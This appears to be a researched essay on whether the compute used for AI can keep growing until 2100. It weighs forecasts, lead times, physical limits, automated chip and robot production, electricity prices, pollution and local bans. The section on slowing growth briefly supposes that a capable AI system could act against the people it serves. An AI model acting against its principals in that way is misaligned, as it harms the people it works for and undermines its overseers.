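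Her figure for the size of the largest run was even closer. Multiplying $1 billion by 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, and xAI trained Grok 4 that year with about 5 × 10^26. Two errors seem to have cancelled out, because developers probably paid half of what she expected and got slightly more than twice as much computation for each dollar. The most expensive published run cost about $1 million when she wrote, and costs have since risen about 3.5-fold a year, which gives about $500 million for 2025.

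This is an impressive result for a forecast made in 2020, but it covers only the years in which Cotra expected a boom. Her slower growth starts in 2025, and there is little sign of it so far. If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will reach her cap around 2030, twelve years earlier than she forecast. She would then have been wrong about the pace of spending but not about the limit, which faster spending would reach sooner.

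Critics of the model have mostly objected that too little work went into these inputs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on how much compute AI would need. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her for using single values for inputs such as the halving time of prices, where a range would have shown how unsure she was. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the whole model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten replies that this hardly mattered, because advanced AI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. That is a fair reply if the aim is to predict AI, but it doesn't answer Nostalgebraist's objection if the aim is to predict compute in 2100.

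Cotra also treats prices and spending as independent. Chip makers fund research from chip sales, so if sales stop growing quickly, research budgets probably will too. Prices may then fall more slowly than they did during the boom, which would make growth after the boom slower than the 36% a year in the middle of her forecast.

### Earlier forecasts that money would run out

Others had asked before Cotra when AI developers would run out of money, and they expected it to happen much sooner. Most of them started from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012, or growing more than tenfold a year.

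Ryan Carey, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), separated this growth into cheaper hardware and higher spending. For hardware he used AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which found that the lowest price of compute was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, after decades of falling tenfold every four. At that rate, cheaper hardware could explain only a small part of the trend, so higher spending had to explain the rest. Carey assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of American output on a project, and concluded that the trend would end between 2021 and 2028.

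In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues examined how much extra compute each past gain in accuracy had required on tasks such as image recognition. They found that the need for compute was growing faster than hardware was improving, and called the trend "economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable", as *Transformative AI and Compute* reports.

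Two years later Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar case in *AI and Compute* (2022). In their simplest projection, compute doubles every 3.4 months and its price never changes, so a run that cost $5 million in 2020 would cost more than $10 trillion in 2026, about a third of what the United States produces in a year.

No run costs anything like that, yet the largest runs have kept growing. One reason is that OpenAI's trend was too steep. Later analysis with more data found that compute doubled about every six months, and according to Epoch AI the faster trend was already ending when OpenAI published it. Over eight years, the faster rate would lead to several thousand times as much compute as the slower one. Hardware also improved faster than in Carey's data, with compute per dollar rising tenfold in a little over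 eight years.

The other reason is that AI was still cheap. One percent of American output is more than 100,000 times the cost of a $1 million training run, so costs could rise 3.5-fold a year for a decade before reaching that level.

These forecasters were right that a tenfold yearly increase couldn't go on. Growth continued at a slower but still very fast rate, so the many readers who concluded that it would soon stop were wrong. Carey's last date, 2028, hasn't passed yet. At today's rate of increase, his limit of 1% of output would be reached around 2030, so he may have been wrong by only a couple of years.

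### Longer lead times

Spending could also slow well before it reaches any limit on what people can afford. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that it will, because bigger projects take longer to build and investors want to see results before paying for the next one.

Edelman and Ho argue that investors will scale up in steps because returns are uncertain. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times more, and the loss would be enormous if AI then earned less than hoped. A sensible investor would pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the product, look at the revenue and decide again. GATE, an economic model of AI investment, puts the optimal investment today at $25 trillion, a result Edelman and Ho call dubious. If investment proceeds in steps, how fast compute grows depends on how long each step takes. This lead time, from planning a project to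 using it, gets longer as projects grow.

| What the developer must arrange | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a fab (a chip factory) substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
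| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Together, the steps add about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which they estimated had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035, which means average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

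The predicted slowdown applies to a company's total stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the chips.

Edelman and Ho raise the main objections themselves. Developers can sometimes build much faster than the table suggests, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could pay to speed up everything else. Investors might also learn to predict revenue from tests of a model instead of waiting for sales. Edelman and Ho allow that a tenfold increase may add only four months.

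Long lead times slow growth only if investors hold back each order until the last one has paid off. A forester who plants 10% more trees every year will eventually harvest 10% more every year, even though the trees take decades to mature. Some companies clearly aren't waiting. Meta's Hyperion data centre, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts, is due in 2029 or 2030, so Meta has committed to it long before anyone can know what the clusters of the next few years will earn.

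Chip sales, the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies and the size of the largest data centre have since grown with no clear slowdown. This is weak evidence against Edelman and Ho. If a very large data centre takes two or three years to build, companies planned most of those opening in 2026 before the argument was published, and the longest delays in the table come from new fabs. The argument can't be fairly tested until the end of the decade.

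Even if they are right, longer lead times would only postpone the economic limit. A trillion-dollar cluster in 2035 would cost a single company about 0.7% of that year's world output. If the cluster's value kept growing 1.5-fold a year, it would exceed annual world output before 2050.

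## The view that new technology and automated industry can sustain growth

The limit on what economies can pay depends on hardware improving no faster than it has lately and the economy continuing to grow about 3% a year. Optimists reject one or both assumptions. Some expect a new technology to take over when silicon chips stop improving, as chips took over from earlier machines. Others expect AI to design the chips and run the factories, so that the economy grows much faster and can afford far more compute.

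### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

The historical argument owes its fame to an inventor and futurist. Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, after inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn:

- electromechanical calculators, like those that processed the 1890 US census
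- relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes
- vacuum tubes, also called valves, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
- single transistors
- integrated circuits

The price-performance of computing doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time Kurzweil wrote. Growth had continued through four changes of technology and had sped up.

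Kurzweil explains sustained growth in computing power with S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and by the time its progress slows, engineers have moved to another. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. Optical, DNA and quantum computing were other candidates.

Kurzweil also offers a simple model, in which he assumes that the computing speed a dollar buys (V) is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers (W). He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use computers to design computers. W therefore grows in proportion to its own size, so both W and V grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate goes up, which gives what he calls a double exponential.

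The result depends mostly on the assumption that V is proportional to W, which means that each new piece of knowledge adds as much speed as the last. If discoveries get harder to make, or add less speed, the same loop produces slower growth.

### How Kurzweil's forecast has fared

Kurzweil's essay forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, in about 2023. An Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000 that year and did 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Adjusted for inflation since the essay, $1,000 therefore bought about 10^14 operations per second, less than a hundredth of his forecast. At the recent rate of improvement, it will buy the forecast amount around 2035.

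The acceleration has reversed. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance should now double in less than a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3, so even the fast end is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. Kurzweil now says that price-performance follows a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means steady exponential growth. He told Science Friday that it rose from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion for recent hardware, a doubling roughly every year and a half. In 2001 he had stressed that the line was not straight.

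A sixth technology hasn't taken over either. AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits, and most of the stacking so far is in the memory beside the processor. The old technology has lasted longer than Kurzweil expected, which is mildly good news for optimists but also means the switch he predicted is still untested.

The choice of data is also a problem, because forty-nine famous machines are a small sample of all the computers ever built, and whoever picks them has some control over the shape of the curve. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) calls Kurzweil a master of producing exponential plots and warns about data selection, a point he credits to Jürgen Schmidhuber.

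Even perfect data would contain only four handovers. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of another success from a short record, gives a five in six chance after four successes in four attempts. That is probably too high, because if one of the handovers had failed, the trend would have ended and nobody would be citing it.

A technology that replaced silicon would also have far less room to improve energy efficiency than those that replaced vacuum tubes. At the rate Koomey found, efficiency improved by nearly twelve orders of magnitude between 1946 and 2009. Today's AI data centres are only about seven orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit. The limit would not constrain new machines that could avoid erasing information.

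Kurzweil's own formula suggests that the limits of matter and energy would matter this century, though he wrote that they would not. In a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimate that physics would allow about 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth. On Kurzweil's curve, a single $1,000 computer would match that in about 2062.

### AI that designs chips and builds them

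The argument from automation doesn't depend on any particular new technology. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes two feedback loops in hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that engineers now do at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Better chips run more AI, which designs still better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, which run more AI and robots. Hutter makes the same distinction between an "inward" explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, and an "outward" one, which turns more and more matter into computers of fixed quality.

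(Forethought also discusses a software loop. It would make each operation more useful but would not add any operations.)

Hutter repeats an old argument about how quickly the chip technology loop could accelerate. Suppose it takes researchers two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are AIs running on those computers, then after the first doubling they think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, then three, and so on. The steps add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite.

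Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, and acknowledges that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier. The argument also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought, and it leaves out the parts of chip research that don't run on a computer, such as building a test line, growing a crystal or waiting for a machine to arrive.

For the production loop, the most careful case is Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Today an economy can turn its output into more machines but not into more workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, it can do both. Write output as

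Y = A × K^β

where K stands for all the machines, including the AI workers, and A for the level of technology. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Technology improves too, because a bigger economy pays for more research, though ideas get harder to find. From estimates for the US economy, doubling research effort eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. Doubling everything therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32). If β is above 0.68, output more than doubles, the next round of investment is larger still in proportion, and growth accelerates.

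β could fall below that if something important can't be doubled, such as land or sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to stop growth from taking off. They put the chance of "explosive" growth this century, meaning at least 30% a year, at about even if AI can do nearly all human work.

If output grew 30% a year, spending on compute kept its share of output, and price-performance kept improving 49% a year, compute would nearly double every year. That is still slower than the present boom, which could continue only if spending kept rising 68% a year, more than twice the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

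### Are physical limits too distant to matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu think fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because "we're simply too far" from them. People use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Physics would allow 10^40 FLOP a year. If a simulated worker needs as much computing as a human brain, that could run 10^17 workers, about ten million times the world's population.

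This is a good argument that limits would not stop growth from *starting*, but their own numbers give less reason to think it could last until 2100. By the end of 2026, the world will have bought AI chips able to do about 3 × 10^30 FLOP a year. From there, capacity would reach 10^40 FLOP a year in about 2090 if it grew at the pace of Moore's law, or in about 2051 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

Their figures for land show the same thing. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold. If land use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up all the habitable land in less than twenty years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this is enough room for explosive growth if the move to full automation takes twenty years or less. That's fair, but it only supports a claim about a couple of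 decades of fast growth, and 2100 is 74 years away.

### GATE and the $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most complete attempt to put these loops into one model. In it, investment buys chips and research. More compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and some of that output goes back into chips and research. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

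The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), builds in several brakes. Costs rise more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and about 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. Hardware improvement also slows as it nears a ceiling. The modellers multiply its growth rate by

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

where H is the compute that a dollar buys now, H_0 is the starting value and H_max is the ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, counted in orders of magnitude, the fraction is one half, and hardware improves at half the rate it would have without a ceiling. So even in a model friendly to fast growth, steady exponential improvement takes ever more research to sustain.

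The planner still wants to spend an enormous amount. The $25 trillion that Edelman and Ho found dubious is about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work, getting that AI even a little sooner would justify spending a huge amount.

Potlogea and Ho admit they don't know what explains most of the gap between this figure and what companies actually invest. AI companies capture only part of the benefits they create, and investors can't be sure full automation is possible, but adding both considerations to the model lowers the optimal share only to about 15% of world output. Other possible explanations they mention are future regulation, taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They also concede that investors may see something the model gets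 wrong.

There are good reasons to think the model gets things wrong. Under its default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI points out that the model lets AI replace all human labour without robots, though much of that work would need them in practice. Epoch AI also advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions. The model includes electricity supply and chip-making capacity only indirectly, through the cost of expanding quickly, even though a chip production loop would have to expand both.

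Potlogea and Ho nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They may be right, but even if the $25 trillion figure were correct, it would matter little for 2100, because AI's share of world output can rise from 1% to 24% only once. That rise would multiply spending by 24, which is between four and five doublings, or about nine years of growth at the pace of Moore's law. Any further growth would have to come from a larger economy or better chips.

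### How much room the loops have

Forethought's note estimates how far the loops could go if only physical limits constrained them. The estimate is explicitly rough and excludes regulation, diminishing returns and everything else that could slow progress much sooner.

- **Chip technology: about 6 orders of magnitude.** Ordinary chips account for about 2 of these. Getting all 6 means approaching the Landauer limit, at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule against roughly 10^13 for good chips in 2025. Reversible computing might go further.
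- **Energy on Earth: about 5 orders.** AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses.
- **Energy in space: about 9 more orders,** if solar collectors captured the Sun's entire output.

Computing capacity is energy efficiency multiplied by power supply, so their potential gains combine to allow 11 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth, or 20 with the Sun's entire output. At the pace of Moore's law, growth from the end of 2026 would reach the Earth-based limit in about 2100. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in the mid-2050s, and capturing all of the Sun's output would extend growth by only a little over twenty years, to the late 2070s.

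AI has already used some of this room for growth. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 would draw almost 0.9% of that at full power. If AI compute grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and becomes 40% more efficient, capacity will reach about 57 gigawatts, or 1.6%. The share could then grow only 6- to 19-fold, rather than a hundredfold, before reaching Forethought's upper range of 10% to 30%. This removes most of an order of magnitude, leaving about 10 of the 11 orders of magnitude.

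However, Forethought also erred in the other direction. It rounded both Earth-based figures down and started from chips several times more efficient than the average AI data centre, once cooling and older hardware are counted. Comparing its ceiling directly with the compute the world will have at the end of 2026 gives almost 12 orders of magnitude. The answer is somewhere between 10 and 12.

GATE has a much lower ceiling of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. This figure assumes that ordinary chips reach their maximum possible efficiency, 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, and run on 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

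| Ceiling | Room left at the end of 2026 | Lasts at Moore's-law pace until | Lasts at 2.5-fold a year until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GATE: ordinary chips, 1% of the Earth's sunlight | just under 8 orders | about 2079 | about 2047 |
| Forethought: chips near the Landauer limit, energy on Earth | 10 to 12 orders | 2093 to 2107 | 2052 to 2057 |
| Forethought: the same chips, all the Sun's output | 19 to 21 orders | after 2150 | 2075 to 2080 |

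The two Earth-based ceilings assume nearly the same amount of power, around 2 × 10^15 watts, and differ almost entirely because they assume different chips. Automated industry therefore can't sustain Moore's-law growth until 2100 by itself. Even with tens of thousands of times as much power as AI has today, ordinary chips could sustain that growth only until about 2080. Further growth would require a new technology to replace them, so the argument from automation also depends on something like Kurzweil's argument.

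### What the loops look like in 2026

If AI were already speeding up chip design, chips should be improving faster than they used to, but there is little evidence that they are. The faster gains in price-performance since 2023 came mostly from the move to Blackwell, and one product generation is not enough to establish a trend. Epoch AI's series also stops at the end of 2025, and chips take years to design, so the series can't show what the much stronger AI of 2026 might contribute.

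AI already helps design chips. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its TPU chips. But layout is one step among many, and a finished design still needs a factory. ASML's chipmaking machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Epoch AI's Edelman and Ho accept that robots and AI could shorten the lead times they describe, though they call the idea very speculative.

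The fastest recent gains have come from using chips more efficiently. Jason Li of Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The difference presumably comes from better software and better-balanced machines, which help AI users but don't add computing power.

The best evidence on the production loop concerns robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this, because most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which already do real work in factories, are a more realistic guide. Manufacturers made about 570,000 of them, and output was doubling only every eight years.

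Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Price might not be much of an obstacle. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and expects it to fall about 20% with each doubling of production. Increasing production from 10,000 to 10 million a year would bring the cost down to about $11,000. Still, billions of people do physical work, and building a billion robots at 10 million a year would take a century, so production would need several more doublings before robots could replace much of the world's manual labour.

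Wartime production shows roughly how fast industry can expand when money is not a constraint. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of tanks almost 4.5-fold. Both fell sharply once demand ended. New AI capacity is already growing 2.5-fold a year, so automation would have to speed up an industry that is expanding almost as fast as wartime fighter production did.

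Chips are also harder to make than robots. The part most likely to limit humanoid production is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, because the gears need only micrometre accuracy and can be made without clean rooms. Chip factories need clean rooms and nanometre accuracy, so the number of robots can probably grow faster than the number of chip factories, which robots might one day help to build.

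Their estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. They expect such robots to matter only after the first few waves of production, when they could shorten the timelines considerably. Nobody has yet measured how fast robots could build more robots.

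## The view that the price is too high even if it can be paid

Factories that build more factories would still need land, water and electricity that other people use. Those who hold the fourth view object that these people never agreed to bear the burdens of growth and may get little in return.

Most of these harms grow with the electricity that computers use, so the objection is much stronger against the boom than against slower growth. Even if chips keep getting 40% more efficient every year, computers' electricity use would multiply by about 1.8 each year at the boom's pace, but would only double by 2100 at the Moore's-law pace.

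### Household electricity bills

The best evidence comes from PJM, which runs the largest American grid and serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions that set what power stations are paid to be available in a later year, and customers cover those payments through their bills. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024 to $334 for 2027, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review by Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026). Without a temporary cap, the 2027 price would have reached nearly $530.

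Every power station in the auction gets the price of the last one PJM needs. A fairly small increase in demand therefore raises the price of supply that households would have needed anyway. PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, blames data centres for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Each auction covers a year, so this comes to about $110 a year for every person PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

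These charges are only part of the cost of power. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far that year. Data center load's 9% share is about $5 billion, less than a third of the increase.

Defenders of data centres answer that new customers can make electricity cheaper. A grid costs nearly the same to maintain however much power flows through it, so selling more power lowers the maintenance cost per unit. From 2019 to 2024, states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases. Rivera Rivota and colleagues also cite an estimate that a typical 100-megawatt data centre paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve.

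The effect reverses when new supply costs more than the existing average and all customers share the cost. Household electricity prices roughly tracked inflation until 2024, then rose more than twice as fast in 2025, so the reassuring record mostly covers the years before the boom. Google's charitable arm helped pay for the Columbia review, but the review also includes findings unfavourable to the industry, such as the $4.3 billion that customers in seven PJM states paid in 2024 for power lines to connect data centres.

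Storms, wildfires, old equipment and the price of gas have also raised bills, as the consultancy E3 points out in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). E3 cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found only a small average rise in rates after data centres first came to a county, but adds that the effect of today's much larger clusters needs more study. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis blame PJM itself, and estimate that errors in its planning model will have cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They may well be right, but a badly designed auction and a surge in demand can both raise the bills that households pay.

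Texas households may be the next to pay more for electricity because of data centres. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the 371 data centre projects announced there, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Developers tend to announce more than they build, so the real increase will probably be smaller.

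### Water, air and carbon

Data centres use little water by national standards. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites an estimate by Xiao and You that American AI servers will need 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres a year between 2024 and 2030, including the water used to generate their electricity. That is well under 1% of what the country uses.

A town can still have a serious problem, because its pipes and pumps must meet demand on the hottest days of the year, when data centres that cool by evaporation need the most water. Enlarging a water system for this can cost from $25 million to more than $400 million. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) cites The Dalles in Oregon, which wants more water from the Mount Hood forest as Google's demand grows. Companies can avoid most of this problem by cooling with sealed loops or air, but those methods usually use more electricity.

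Air pollution is also local, and it gets worse when developers bring their own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) traced a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines to the turbines at one site. Backup generators pollute even when the grid never fails, because operators have to test them. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) calculates that testing ten 2.5-megawatt diesel generators releases about 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. A one-gigawatt data centre with full backup would have 400 such generators, and testing them would release about 480 tonnes a year. Exhaust treatment can remove most nitrogen oxides, so regulators could prevent much of this harm by requiring it.

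Those tests matter little for the climate. They would release about 52,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while generating a gigawatt of average American electricity all year releases about 3 million tonnes. At full power, the world's 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 would cause roughly 120 million tonnes a year, or 0.3% of global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

If AI's electricity use kept growing 1.8-fold a year and the electricity got no cleaner, AI's emissions would pass 5% of today's total in about five years. People often reply that a single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave does in ten seconds, a comparison that appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a good reason not to feel guilty about asking a question, but it doesn't measure the total. A better reply is that solar, wind and nuclear plants could cut the emissions to almost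 nothing, provided that companies build them as fast as they build data centres and don't simply buy clean power that other customers would have used.

### Dearer memory

AI also competes with other products for chips. According to the memory maker Micron, the stacked memory in AI accelerators takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so each bit made for AI displaces several that could have gone into phones and laptops. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply its larger customers. Memory for other products has become more expensive as a result.

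Memory has gone through many shortages, which have usually ended in a glut because high prices led manufacturers to build factories. But a new factory takes years to build. Demand that grows 2.5-fold a year could rise faster than manufacturers can add capacity, while demand that doubles every two years would give them more time to catch up.

Higher prices are also a different kind of harm from air pollution, because they mostly transfer money from one group to another. Phone buyers' losses go to memory makers, and households' losses in PJM's auctions go mostly to the owners of power stations. When a turbine's pollution damages its neighbours' health, nobody gains the health they lose. Economists therefore tend to worry more about the pollution than about the price rise, which destroys little wealth. The people who lose money may disagree, and they can vote accordingly.

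### Votes and bans

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry won only one. More than half of the measures were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and towns such as Granville and Piqua banned them outright. One community in Wisconsin will now vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

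The margins were often wide. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote, and counts thirteen states instead of ten. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

These towns are not a fair sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organised. But in a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted. Data centres bring jobs and property tax, but states sometimes give away part of that benefit in tax breaks. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion.

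In July, New York's governor halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). At the time, large projects with a combined demand of more than 12 gigawatts were seeking grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. The incoming governors of Maine and Georgia have called for a pause.

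Other countries have set limits too. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has approved only limited new capacity since 2022. In Ireland, where data centres use about a fifth of all electricity, the grid operator refused new connections around Dublin for several years. Google recently halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026).

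### What a refusal can stop

A town that refuses a data centre can't stop the chips from being installed somewhere else. After Singapore stopped approving projects, developers built heavily in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. AI training is especially easy to move because nobody needs to be near the computer. If enough places refuse, data centres will tend to be built where power is cheap and the neighbours have the least say, which most opponents don't want.

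To make much difference by 2100, opponents would have to lower the growth rate as well as the amount built. If they stopped half of all planned capacity every year, forever, the world would have half as much compute as otherwise, but compute would grow just as fast and, at Moore's-law pace, reach each level only two years late. Something like this may already be happening. The Week cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may open in the near term, though local opposition is only one cause, along with shortages of workers, turbines and grid connections.

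Opposition could lower the growth rate if every new site were harder to get than the last. In July the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that restrictions and moratoriums could make data centre projects riskier to lend to, Utility Dive reported. If opposition lengthened the doubling time from two years to two and a half, compute in 2100 would be about 170 times smaller.

Limits on making chips would be much harder to escape than limits on the data centers that house them. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which print the finest chip patterns, and only a few companies run the most advanced factories. A few governments could therefore slow growth worldwide if they agreed to. Electricity and water use have so far not been the strongest reasons to do so.

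### Slowing growth because of what it could build

More compute tends to make AI more capable, and developers' methods for controlling it are imperfect. A capable enough system could help people carry out terrible attacks, or could itself act against the people it is supposed to serve. Slower growth in compute would give researchers more time to work out how to prevent this. The risk also extends to people who live far from any data centre and never use AI.

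Some opponents have taken this argument to court. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The companies can't easily dismiss a danger their leaders have warned about, but a court may still doubt that it can halt a technology under a law about business practices.

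Later that month Anthropic chose to slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which is how reliably a model does what people intend. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

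One company's pause does even less to slow the growth of compute. Chip factories kept running, and at the boom's pace the world's AI compute grows by about 11% in six weeks. If developers stop training for longer while chips pile up, the first run after the pause can be far larger than the last one before it. A pause meant to slow AI for long would therefore have to cover chips as well as training.

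Limiting compute would not stop AI from improving. According to Astral Codex Ten, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, so a limit on training compute would have to tighten at the same rate to hold capabilities constant. But developers need compute to test new algorithms, so scarcer chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

Opponents of slowing also point out that careful companies might stop while careless ones carried on, and that a worldwide limit would need inspections that rival governments may refuse. Some of the harm from delay would fall on people who would have benefited from faster medical research, and nobody would have asked them either. There is also reason to suspect the companies' motives. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that a coordinated slowdown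 could ease the financial pressure on AI developers, though no public evidence shows that this is why some have called for one.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing giant general models with groups of small specialist models, some of which could run on phones. They expect each answer to take orders of magnitude less energy. If this works, society could get much of the benefit of AI with fewer data centres. But cheaper computing has so far led people to buy more of it, and general models have kept improving, so it would be unwise to count on this outcome.

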